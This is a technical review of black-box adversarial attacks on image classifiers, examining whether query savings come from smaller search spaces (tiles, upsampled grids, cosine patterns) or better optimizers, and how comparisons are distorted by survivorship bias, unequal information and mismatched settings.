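# Search space or optimizer: what makes black-box attacks on image classifiers query-efficient

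## Fooling an image classifier with queries alone

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that the classifier gets its class wrong, although a person would still see the same object in it. The alteration, called a perturbation, is an array of small numbers added to the image, one for each colour value. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can find a good perturbation by differentiating the classifier's error with respect to the pixels and changing the pixel values in the direction that increases the error.

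Most people who use a classifier send an image to a service and receive a label and perhaps some confidence scores, but know nothing about the network behind it. An attack under these conditions is called a black-box attack. It relies on queries, each consisting of one image submitted to the target classifier and the answer received. Queries take time and often cost money. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cited a commercial detector of indecent images whose operator charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack of a million queries costs about $2,400.

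Much of the research on black-box attacks therefore tries to reduce the number of queries. An attacker can do this with a better optimizer, which is the rule that uses past answers to choose the next query, or with a smaller search space, which is the set of perturbations the attack considers. Many published attacks do both.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Let x be the original image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Let L be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. In the formulation of Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, an untargeted attack is the problem

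maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size and ε is the limit on it. Most papers add that x + δ must still be an image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Two measures of perturbation size are most common. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, a coordinate being one colour channel of one pixel. A common limit for photographs is ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under this norm, the attacker can change every coordinate by the full limit at once. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the coordinates share one limit. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that once an l2 perturbation has reached its limit, changing one part of the image more requires changing another part less. Some attackers instead look for the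 smallest perturbation that causes an error. This takes considerably more queries than staying within a fixed limit, so Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly leave such attacks out of their comparisons.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker chose in advance. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore maximises −L(x + δ, t), where t is the target class. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, and experimenters usually allow more queries for them. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

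The loss commonly takes one of two forms. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The margin loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker minimises the margin loss, which drops below zero exactly when the classifier errs, so it also serves as a test of success. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it reaches a negative margin within the allowed number of queries. According to *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), the margin loss in one well-known attack implicitly follows the nearest decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted label changes, whereas cross-entropy removes that guidance and lets the search drift. Two attacks with the same optimizer and search space can therefore differ in their query counts because of the loss alone.

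The information in each answer matters at least as much. In a score-based attack, the answer contains the class probabilities or the logits, which are the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. In a decision-based attack, also called hard-label, it contains only the predicted label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient. The hard-label objective in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) shows why. It equals 0 if the classifier errs and −1 if it does not, so an attacker who starts from the correctly classified image sees −1 in every direction and cannot tell which way to move.

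Some attacks work around this flatness. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes the Boundary Attack as starting from an image already in the target class and taking random steps, rejecting any that leave the class. Ilyas and colleagues instead construct a score by making many noisy copies of the current image and recording how highly the target label ranks on average. This score behaves somewhat like a probability, but each value requires one query per noisy copy.

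The last element of the threat model is the query budget, the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one image. Shukla and colleagues observed in 2020 that papers typically set it on the order of 10,000 or 100,000, while they used budgets of up to 1,000.

### Why dimension is the obstacle

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard input size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that appears throughout this literature, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 coordinates.

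These figures would matter little if the attacker had the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along every coordinate. An attacker who has the gradient can use projected gradient descent, the standard white-box method, which steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the norm limit if needed, and repeats. The step uses only the sign of each slope under the l-infinity norm and the gradient scaled to unit length under l2.

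A black-box attacker can imitate this with finite differences. To measure the slope of the loss in some direction v, she queries the image twice, once as it is and once after a small step h along v, and computes

(L(x + hv, y) − L(x, y)) / h.

Doing this for each coordinate in turn yields the whole gradient. For Inception v3 it takes 268,204 queries, one per coordinate and one for the starting point. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate in *GenAttack* that the more accurate two-sided version, with a query on either side of the starting point, takes 536,406. Each gradient is used for a single step, and an attack may need many. With 10,000 queries, an attacker can estimate less than 4% of one gradient. ZOO, a 2017 attack built on finite differences, needs fewer queries per step because it updates selected coordinates at two queries each, but it can converge slowly when there are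 hundreds of thousands of coordinates.

An attacker can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Prior Convictions* by corrupting the true gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. They kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates, gave the others a random sign, and took one step with ε = 0.05. The classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong. Since random signs are right half the time, about 60% of all the signs were correct, only modestly better than chance. The attacker can therefore look for a direction that agrees reasonably well with the gradient instead of measuring the gradient itself.

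High dimension also hampers methods that never estimate a gradient. In *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) write that the number of pixels makes any derivative-free method, one that uses only function values, impractical unless the attacker first reduces the dimension. This is too strong as a claim about queries, because their illustration concerns computer memory and the 2018 attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeds in the full pixel space. But the concern about dimension explains why so many attackers have looked for a smaller space.

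### The optimizers

The methods below all run the same loop. The attacker queries the classifier with one or more perturbed images and uses the outputs to choose the next ones.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, replace the coordinate directions of finite differences with random ones. In Ilyas and colleagues' version, the attacker draws n random Gaussian directions u, each with one entry per image coordinate, and queries the classifier at the image shifted by σu and by −σu. She multiplies each direction by the difference between its two loss values, adds up the results and divides by 2nσ. The total points towards directions that raise the loss and approximates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of it. She then takes a projected step along the sign of this estimate and draws new directions. She chooses how many queries, N, to use for each estimate, and a total budget of Q queries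 then allows Q/N steps.

NES discards each gradient estimate after use. Ilyas and colleagues found this wasteful because successive gradients during an attack point in much the same direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical directions). Their remedy comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the loss of the action taken. The attacker keeps a running estimate of the gradient, the latent vector v. In each round, she draws a random direction u and makes two queries, one with the image displaced along v plus a little of u and the other along v minus a little of u. The vector v shifts towards u if the first query gives the higher loss, and away from u if the second does. The image then moves along the updated v, which carries over to the next round.

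Random search doesn't estimate the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace it to work by Rastrigin in 1963. The attacker adds a random change to the current perturbation, keeps the result if the loss improves and discards it otherwise, then repeats. How well this works depends on the proposal distribution, the probability distribution from which the changes are drawn. If it produces only changes of a certain shape, it also limits which perturbations the attack can reach, so the optimizer and the search space can't be cleanly separated.

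The (1+1) evolution strategy, or (1+1)-ES, is random search with an adaptive step size. The name refers to one parent and one child. In the version Meunier and colleagues use, the child is the parent plus a random displacement. If the child is at least as good, it replaces the parent and the step size doubles; otherwise, the step size shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4). Four failures therefore undo one doubling, so the step size settles where about one child in five succeeds. The displacement can come from a Gaussian or a Cauchy distribution, whose heavier tails produce an occasional very large step.

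CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns in which directions to take large steps. As Hansen (2016) describes in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, the algorithm starts each generation by drawing several candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m, overall step size σ and covariance matrix C, which determines the distribution's shape. It ranks the candidates by loss and sets the new mean to a weighted average of the best ones, giving higher-ranked candidates more weight. It then updates C to make steps like the successful ones more likely, and increases or decreases σ depending on how closely the mean's recent moves align in direction.

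Full CMA-ES has to store and factorise a covariance matrix, which for 150,528 coordinates has some 11.3 billion distinct entries. Meunier and colleagues call it "catastrophically slow in high dimension" and also test a diagonal form, which keeps a separate step size for every coordinate and ignores the correlations between them. The computation this form needs grows in proportion to the dimension. They also note that (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES both count as natural evolution strategies in the wide sense. In the attack literature, however, "NES" nearly always means the gradient estimator described above.

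Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates. In GenAttack, the targeted attack of Alzantot and colleagues, these are perturbed copies of the original image, usually six. A copy's fitness is the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' combined probability. The fittest copy passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill each remaining place, the algorithm picks two parents at random, favoring fit ones, and builds a child by taking every coordinate from one parent or the other. It then adds random noise to some coordinates (mutation) and clips the result to the norm limit. The population is so small because evaluating each member takes a query.

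Bayesian optimization uses a lot of computation between queries so that it needs few of them. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes its two parts. A statistical model, almost always a Gaussian process, predicts the value at every untried point and gives a margin of uncertainty, assuming that nearby points have similar values. An acquisition function uses these to estimate how useful a query at each point would be. The usual one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the point would beat the best value so far, counting a shortfall as zero. The algorithm queries the point with the highest estimate, updates the model, and repeats. Frazier recommends the method for problems with fewer than about 20 dimensions and a few hundred evaluations. That number of evaluations suits an attacker on a tight query budget very well, but the attacker's problem exceeds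 the dimension limit by four orders of magnitude. Ughi and colleagues adapted a related non-probabilistic method, BOBYQA, which fits a quadratic surface to recent query results and moves to its lowest point within a region where the fit seems reliable.

### Two changes at once

Most of these optimizers were paired with a smaller search space. The paper that introduced the bandit attack also introduced tiling, in which all the pixels of a square block share one value. Meunier and colleagues combined tiling with evolution strategies. Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic algorithm to evolve a small grid of noise, then enlarged it to the size of the image. Bayesian optimization needed a low-dimensional search space, so *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) relied on upsampling from a low dimension. The hard-label attack of the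 following year added low-frequency wave patterns.

The headline figures are hard to interpret as a result. GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception v3, and the GenAttack paper took its results as a sign of the promise of evolutionary algorithms. But GenAttack combined a genetic algorithm with a smaller search space and a schedule for its mutation settings, while ZOO combined coordinate-wise finite differences with its own dimension reduction. Ughi and colleagues add that many of the attacks that followed ZOO were developed in parallel, and that nobody had yet compared them in a consistent setting, such as on the same network. When an attack uses both a new optimizer and a smaller search space, such figures don't show how much each contributes to the saving in queries.

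## How to tell which part of an attack earned the gain

To divide a saving in queries between the search space and the optimizer, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. The boundary between them is clear for most attacks, but for a few it is a matter of convention, and the convention affects which one the saving is attributed to.

### The parts of an attack

The parameterization is a rule D that turns a vector z of m numbers into a full-size perturbation, δ = D(z). The search space is the set of perturbations that D can produce. If an attacker works on individual pixels, m equals n, the number of coordinates in the image, and D leaves z unchanged. If she works on tiles of 4 by 4 pixels in a 224 by 224 colour image, D copies each number into the 16 pixels of its tile. There are 56 by 56 tiles in each of three channels, so m is 9,408, while n is 150,528.

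Search spaces with the same m can contain different perturbations. In *You Only Query Once* (2021), z is a small patch that D repeats across the whole picture. A patch of 56 by 56 pixels has 9,408 numbers, the same as the tiles, but it produces fine repeating textures instead of the tiles' coarse blocks.

The starting point, which is the first perturbation the attacker submits, can account for much of the gain. In *SoK* (2023), Suya, Suri and colleagues ran Square Attack, the random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, against Inception v3. Its first query, a random perturbation, fooled the network on about 35% of the images. The optimizer played no part in those successes, because the attack had not yet received any answer from the network.

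After the start, the attack runs a loop of queries. In Hansen's general form, the candidates come from a proposal distribution with parameters θ, and an update rule computes the next θ from the current one and the query results. In CMA-ES, θ consists of the mean, the step size and the covariance matrix. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) describes NES and several later attacks in the same terms, then replaces the usual Gaussian with a more flexible distribution represented by a neural network.

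Many attacks also have a refinement schedule, which sets when they move from coarse changes to fine ones. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, measured the schedule's effect by changing only when Square Attack shrinks its squares. Shrinking them earlier raised the average on Inception v3 from 218 queries to 272. A milder change to the schedule raised the Inception v3 average to 236 but lowered the average on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, from 78 to 74.

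The optimizer consists of the proposal distribution, the update rule and the schedule. An experimenter can replace it without changing D. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) did this by running (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES on the same encoding, a small three-channel array that the attack enlarges to the size of the image.

### Where the search space ends

The division looks less firm once the attacker samples at random. Suppose D is a matrix, and she draws the m entries of z independently from a standard Gaussian and submits Dz. A Gaussian vector stays Gaussian under a linear map, and since z has the identity matrix I as its covariance,

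covariance of Dz = D I Dᵀ = DDᵀ,

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. Her queries would have had exactly the same distribution if she had never thought of tiles and had drawn all n pixel values from a Gaussian with covariance DDᵀ.

Suppose four pixels in a row are grouped into two tiles. The matrix D, which copies each tile's value to its pixels, has the rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). DDᵀ has a 1 wherever two pixels share a tile and a 0 elsewhere. Pixels in the same tile always receive the same value, and pixels in different tiles vary independently, so someone who saw only the queries could not tell whether the attacker had searched a smaller space or sampled from a correlated distribution over all four pixels.

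The equivalence also holds for gradient estimates. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that an NES-style estimator with sampling covariance Σ points on average along Σ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, as long as the loss is approximately quadratic nearby. With Σ = DDᵀ, this is DDᵀ∇L. An attacker who estimates the gradient with respect to z gets Dᵀ∇L on average, and applying D to map this back to image space also gives DDᵀ∇L.

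According to Hansen, choosing a covariance matrix is in general equivalent to choosing a linear change of coordinates. But his covariance matrices give every direction some variance, while the tile matrix gives none to n − m directions. This difference suggests that a choice belongs to the search space if it rules out some perturbations regardless of the classifier's outputs and how long the attack runs. It belongs to the optimizer if it only makes them less likely or delays them.

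Some methods sit very close to this line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues sample with the covariance

Σ = (α/n) I + ((1 − α)/k) UUᵀ,

where the columns of U span a k-dimensional subspace in which they expect to find much of the gradient. At α = 1 the sampler ignores the subspace, and at α = 0 it never leaves it. At α = 0.01 it puts nearly all its variance into the subspace, yet every perturbation remains possible. Going from 0.01 to 0 therefore counts as a change of search space, although the attacker would hardly notice the difference.

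The cut is less artificial than it looks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated which α gives the smallest error for an estimate from a single pair of queries, and found that it is exactly 0 or exactly 1 over large ranges of subspace size and quality. For a three-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, a mixture is best by their formulas only if the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace is between about 0.17 and 0.26. They still used α = 1/2 in their experiments, because in practice one rarely knows how good the subspace is.

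CMA-ES normally starts with an equal spread in all directions. *You Only Query Once* describes it as adapting its covariance to avoid wasting queries on directions that leave the loss unchanged. With enough queries in pixel space, it could learn a covariance close to DDᵀ, the structure that a tiling attacker builds in from the start. Evolution strategies differ in how much of this structure they can learn. Meunier and colleagues note that the covariance of (1+1)-ES has to stay proportional to the identity, so it can learn only a scale. Diagonal CMA-ES cannot learn that two neighbouring pixels should move together. Full CMA-ES can learn any covariance, but a budget of 10,000 queries gives it very little information about a matrix with billions of entries, so building in the structure remains useful.

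An invariance of full CMA-ES provides a useful check. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) states that, for any invertible matrix A and vector b, full CMA-ES behaves identically on f(x) and f(Ax + b) if it starts from the corresponding mean and covariance. Describing an image by all of its cosine patterns instead of its pixels is such a change of coordinates. It is also a rotation, so a starting distribution with equal spread in every direction still has equal spread afterward. Full CMA-ES therefore gains nothing from this change as long as it keeps all the patterns and the norm limit still applies to the pixels, so any saving must come from discarding some patterns. Diagonal CMA-ES lacks this invariance and may do better or worse after a rotation alone.

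*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) changes both the search space and the optimizer. Its attack restricts the search to m dimensions, fewer than the image has. It also learns a diagonal covariance, and at every step it keeps k randomly chosen coordinates of its draw and sets the others to zero. Each step moves in only k dimensions, but the selection changes from step to step, so over a long run the attack can use all m. The choice of k is therefore part of the proposal distribution, not the search space.

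Coarse-to-fine attacks are harder to assign to either the search space or the optimizer. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two that divide the image by a coarse grid, search over the values of its cells, refine the grid and repeat. If the refinement continues down to single pixels, every pixel is reachable and the grids only determine the order of the search, so under the convention above they are part of the optimizer. But a run with a finite budget may never get that far. If it fools the classifier while the cells are still 16 pixels wide, it has searched only a small space. For such attacks, experimenters should also report the finest grid that each run reached.

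The same two attacks allow each cell only the values −ε and +ε, the extremes of the l-infinity limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations under this norm usually take these values almost everywhere. The restriction is part of the search space because it excludes nearly all permitted perturbations, but it does not lower the dimension. In pixel space, each of the 150,528 coordinates is still a separate choice, which leaves 2^150,528 possible combinations. If a tile attack uses only extreme values and the pixel attack it is compared with does not, their search spaces differ in both dimension and allowed values.

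### A crossed comparison

Once the parts have been assigned, an experimenter can run every optimizer in every search space. The figures in this table are invented.

| Average queries (invented figures) | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Tiles | 800 | 300 |

Suppose an established attack uses optimizer A with pixels, and a new paper proposes optimizer B with tiles. The paper can truthfully report that queries fell from 1,600 to 300. But without results for A with tiles and B with pixels, nobody can tell how much of the saving came from the optimizer and how much from the search space.

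Even with all four cells, the answer depends on the order of the changes. Changing the old attack's optimizer first saves 400 queries, and adding the tiles then saves another 900. Adding the tiles first saves 800, and changing the optimizer then saves another 500. The tiles therefore account for 69% of the total saving in the first order and 62% in the second.

The order in which the changes are made matters much more when gains are measured as ratios. Together, the two changes divide the query count by 5.3. If the optimizer is changed first, it divides the count by 1.3 and the tiles then divide it by 4, so the search space looks far more important. If the tiles come first, they divide the count by 2 and the optimizer then divides it by 2.7, so the same data make the optimizer look more important.

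The cause is an interaction between the tiles and the optimizer, with B gaining more from tiles than A does. B with tiles would need 400 queries if the two savings added up, or 600 if the two ratios multiplied, but it needs only 300. The extra saving comes from combining the two changes. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made credits 850 queries to the tiles and 450 to the optimizer, but this splits the extra saving by convention and hides the interaction. Reporting all four query counts is therefore more informative than dividing up the total saving.

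An ordinary ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time from their finished attack, fills only three of the cells. Here, removing the tiles would add 900 queries and removing B would add 500. The sum, 1,400, is more than the whole saving. Adding each component alone to the old attack saves 800 and 400 queries, which together fall 100 short of the whole saving.

In a two-by-two table, "tiles" also stands for one particular tile size, which the experimenter has to choose. The best size may differ between A and B, so tuning it for B and then running A at that size biases the bottom row in B's favour.

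### What has to match

The cells of such a table are comparable only if the runs are otherwise identical, starting with the network and the images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code for the bandit attack skipped the usual image standardization when selecting correctly classified images, so the attack ran on the wrong set. After fixing the bug, they measured a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16-BN, another ImageNet network, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. On Inception v3, they measured an average of 957 queries, compared with the original 1,117.

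Two papers can report different results for the same attack under the same stated settings. Wang also tested the bandit attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The attack failed on 8.4% of the images and averaged 1,339 queries, compared with 3.4% and 957 in the Square Attack paper. Wang doesn't explain the difference. The two sources are much closer for Square Attack itself, with averages of 217 and 197 queries. Chance probably plays a small part, at least for Square Attack, whose average on ResNet-50 was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2 over ten random seeds. Since two measurements of the bandit attack differ by 40% without explanation, a similar gap between two attacks in different papers is weak evidence about their optimizers.

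The attacks being compared have to use the same norm limit and apply it in the same way. SimBA, which tests changes along one fixed direction at a time, is designed to keep the l2 norm of the perturbation small but places no bound on it. To include it in their comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA and counted a success if the final perturbation was within the limit. That is a reasonable way to get a number, but it means SimBA was solving a somewhat different problem from the other attacks.

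*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) compares attacks that ran under different settings. It reports a clear advantage in queries and success rate for its own attack, which had a budget of 3,500 queries, while its competitors had 10,000. It also took the perturbation sizes for most competitors from their own papers. The attack's 100% success rate on the smaller budget counts in its favour. The average query counts are harder to compare, because successes that take more than 3,500 queries raise the average under the larger budget but would count as failures under the smaller one. Differences in perturbation size also matter, because an attack that may change the image more has an easier task.

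A loss that helps one version of an attack can harm another. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the margin loss for untargeted attacks but switched to cross-entropy for targeted ones, because they found the margin loss inefficient there. They suspect that the strongest competing class keeps changing during a targeted attack, so successive changes to the image partly cancel out. A comparison of two optimizers should therefore use the same loss for both, or test each optimizer with both losses.

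Papers document tuning effort less well than any other condition. An attack's inventors usually know its good settings but run rival attacks with their recommended settings, which may suit a different network or norm. In a crossed design, settings that work in 150,528 dimensions may also be poor in 9,408. CMA-ES partly avoids this problem. *You Only Query Once* points out that its internal parameters have prescribed values that depend on the dimension, and that users are generally advised to keep them. Holding CMA-ES fixed across search spaces therefore means keeping the same formulas and letting the values change. Experimenters should tune an attack without such formulas separately in each space, using the same number of trials each time.

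Differences in query counting can distort a comparison between attacks. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that covers small parts of an image with thin opaque rectangles. Its main table compares this attack with IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches. On ResNet-50, with about 2% of the image covered and a limit of 10,000 queries, STROKE averages 796 queries and IMPACT 1,044, a lead of 24%. When Gupta and colleagues reran both attacks with the same hardware, batching and query accounting, IMPACT averaged 839 queries and the lead shrank to 5%. The difference in running time was far larger, at 0.22 seconds per image for STROKE and 22.53 for IMPACT. The two attacks differ both in the shapes they can draw and in how they search, so even the matched figures do not show which difference produced the advantage.

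### Averages that leave out the failures

Hansen writes that any measure of performance has to account for both the effort a search took and the result it achieved. An average query count over successful attacks does not do this, because it includes an image that took 9,000 queries but leaves out one the attack never solved. An attack can therefore have a low average because it fails on every difficult image.

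This distortion, called survivorship bias, is large in a comparison from the Square Attack paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack and SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that uses cosine patterns, on Inception v3 with an l2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They then repeated the calculation on the images where these two attacks and the bandit attack all succeeded.

| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
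|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average queries, each attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Average queries, images where all compared attacks succeeded | 647 | 352 |

In the middle row, SimBA-DCT needs about 40% fewer queries than Square Attack, but on the shared images it needs 84% more. SimBA-DCT's average hardly changes between the rows, which suggests that the shared images include nearly all of its successes. If so, Square Attack needed an average of about 2,800 queries for each of the other images it solved, and these difficult images raise its average in the middle row but are missing from SimBA-DCT's.

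The bias can also favour Square Attack. In the targeted version of the l2 test, with a budget of 60,000 queries, Square Attack averaged 19,794 queries and the bandit attack 20,489. But Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the images, and the bandit attack on 24.5%. If every failure counted as 60,000 queries, Square Attack would average about 33,300 and the bandit attack about 30,200.

Comparing attacks only on images that all of them fooled is fair, but those images don't represent the full test set. The weakest attack limits the comparison to images it can fool, which are mostly easy ones. Adding another weak attack would change the query counts reported for all the others, even though those attacks hadn't changed.

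Gupta and colleagues follow the other common practice and count each failure as using the full query limit. This keeps the difficult images in the average but makes the average depend on the limit. On ResNet-50 with about 1% of the image covered, STROKE succeeded on 90.0% of images within 5,000 queries and averaged 1,045 queries. With a limit of 10,000, its average rose about 40%, to 1,469, even though it succeeded on more images (92.8%). The average over successes alone would also depend on the limit, rising from about 610 queries to 810.

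For some attacks, the query count assigned to failed images has little to do with actual effort. SimBA only adds changes at right angles to one another and cannot undo earlier ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that its success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches the size limit. Doubling the query budget would therefore turn few failures into successes, but it would double the count assigned to each remaining failure. A curve showing the fraction of images solved within each number of queries avoids having to choose a budget or a count for failed images. If there is no room for a curve, success rates at two or three fixed budgets give most of the same information.

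Crossed comparisons are especially prone to survivorship bias. If an optimizer fails often in pixel space and rarely in tile space, its successes are mostly easy images with pixels but a mix of easy and hard ones with tiles. Averaging query counts over successes alone then understates how much the tiles helped, and could even make them look harmful.

### Unequal information and easy images

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers published up to 2023 and sorted them by whether the attacker can send queries, whether she sees all the scores or only the label, and whether she has data or ready-made networks similar to the target. They found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assumed the attacker had less access or information.

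To show how much this can matter, Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, a gradient-estimation attack that takes its search directions from surrogate models, which are networks the attacker owns and can differentiate. The paper introducing ODS-RGF had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues instead gave the same four surrogates to ODS-RGF and to their own attack, Hybrid-Square. Hybrid-Square first uses the surrogates to prepare an adversarial image, tries that image on the target, and runs Square Attack only if it fails.

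| | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, without surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF appears to halve the query count when compared with an attack that has no surrogates. When both attacks have them, ODS-RGF needs more than ten times as many queries as a simple combination of known methods. Most of the gain that seemed to come from a better sampling rule came from the surrogates, which the older attack could use more effectively. This single case shows how large the error can be, but not how common it is. It also shows that a comparison of search spaces or optimizers has to give both attacks the same information.

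An attack with more information can still do worse than one with less. Suya and colleagues also tested targeted attacks that receive the predicted label and its confidence score. Their adaptation of Square Attack to this setting clearly beat the previous best method, which was based on NES. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, outperformed the adaptation over most of the range of query counts. They conclude that a new attack should be compared both with attacks that need less information and with older attacks adapted to use the same information.

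Their other main complaint is about easy tests. On ordinary networks with a generous perturbation limit, nearly every attack succeeds on nearly every image, so success rates are little help in judging which attack is better. In their tests of transfer attacks, which prepare images on surrogates and send no queries while searching, the best and worst methods differed by up to about 30 percentage points against a network trained to resist adversarial examples. They recommend that evaluations routinely include targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and networks trained in this way. Query counts have the same problem. Square Attack fools the network on 35% of images with its first query, and such images lower the average query count of any attack with a good starting point, regardless of how well it learns from the network's answers.

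Suya and colleagues also ask researchers to report running time as well as queries, and their tests show that the two can rank attacks differently. When attacks could see only the predicted label, a Bayesian optimization attack on Inception v3 had the higher success rate at small numbers of queries, while RayS, a faster search over directions, fooled the network on more images in a given time. When attacks could see the full scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures. Suya and colleagues left out another Bayesian attack with better published results because its code ran extremely slowly and did not succeed when they tried it, and its authors did not answer their questions.

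## Tiles, cosine patterns and upsampled grids

Most attacks that shrink the search space use one of a few linear parameterizations. The attacker multiplies a short vector z by a fixed matrix D. Each column of D is a full-size picture, and the entries of z set how much of each picture goes into the perturbation. With tiles, each picture contains one flat square. With upsampled grids, it contains a soft bump, and with cosine patterns, it is a wave that crosses the whole image.

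### From a short vector to a full-size perturbation

Tiling uses each number in a small grid to fill a square of s by s pixels, so an image with sides of d pixels needs 3(d/s)² numbers. The 4-pixel tiles in the earlier example therefore reduce 150,528 coordinates to 9,408.

Bilinear upsampling starts from the same kind of small grid but sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) draws a random grid with d/r values per side, where r is the reduction factor, and enlarges it this way to the size of the image. The grid has 3(d/r)² values in total, so r = 4 again gives 9,408.

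For example, a 2 by 2 grid with 8 and −8 in its top row and −8 and 8 in its bottom row can be enlarged to one colour channel of 4 by 4 pixels by tiling or bilinear interpolation. Tiling copies each value into a square of four pixels. Bilinear interpolation, with each grid value placed at the centre of its square, gives the outer pixels of the top row the nearest grid value. The inner two mix both values in the proportions 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so the second pixel is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × (−8) = 4. Repeating this down the columns fills in the rest.

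| Pixel row | Tiling | Bilinear upsampling | Cosine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 8, 4, −4, −8 | 8, 3.3, −3.3, −8 |
| 2 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 4, 2, −2, −4 | 3.3, 1.4, −1.4, −3.3 |
| 3 | −8, −8, 8, 8 | −4, −2, 2, 4 | −3.3, −1.4, 1.4, 3.3 |
| 4 | −8, −8, 8, 8 | −8, −4, 4, 8 | −8, −3.3, 3.3, 8 |

If the l-infinity limit is 8, the tiles change every pixel by 8. The interpolated version reaches the limit only at the four corners and changes the average pixel by 4.5. The attacker can recover some of the difference by choosing larger grid values and clipping the result. Under an l2 limit, she can scale up the whole pattern instead.

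The last column comes from the discrete cosine transform, or DCT, which JPEG compression also uses. It describes a channel as a weighted sum of d² cosine patterns. The pattern with vertical frequency j and horizontal frequency k has this value at the pixel in row a and column b, counting from zero:

N(j) N(k) cos(π(a + ½)j/d) cos(π(b + ½)k/d),

where N(0) = √(1/d) and N(j) = √(2/d) for every other j. A frequency of 0 means no variation in that direction, and a frequency of j means j half-waves across the image. The column above shows the pattern with j = k = 1, scaled to 8 at the corners. It is very close to the bilinear result.

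The patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the weights have the same l2 norm as the perturbation they produce. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, keep only the weights for the lowest rd frequencies in each direction and set the others to zero. Their r is the fraction kept per side, the inverse of Li and colleagues' reduction factor. The search space has 3(rd)² dimensions. With r = ¼, this is again 9,408, and the finest remaining pattern has a period of about 8 pixels, so each light or dark stripe is about as wide as a 4-pixel tile. But tiles have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, so a tiled perturbation is only approximately low-frequency.

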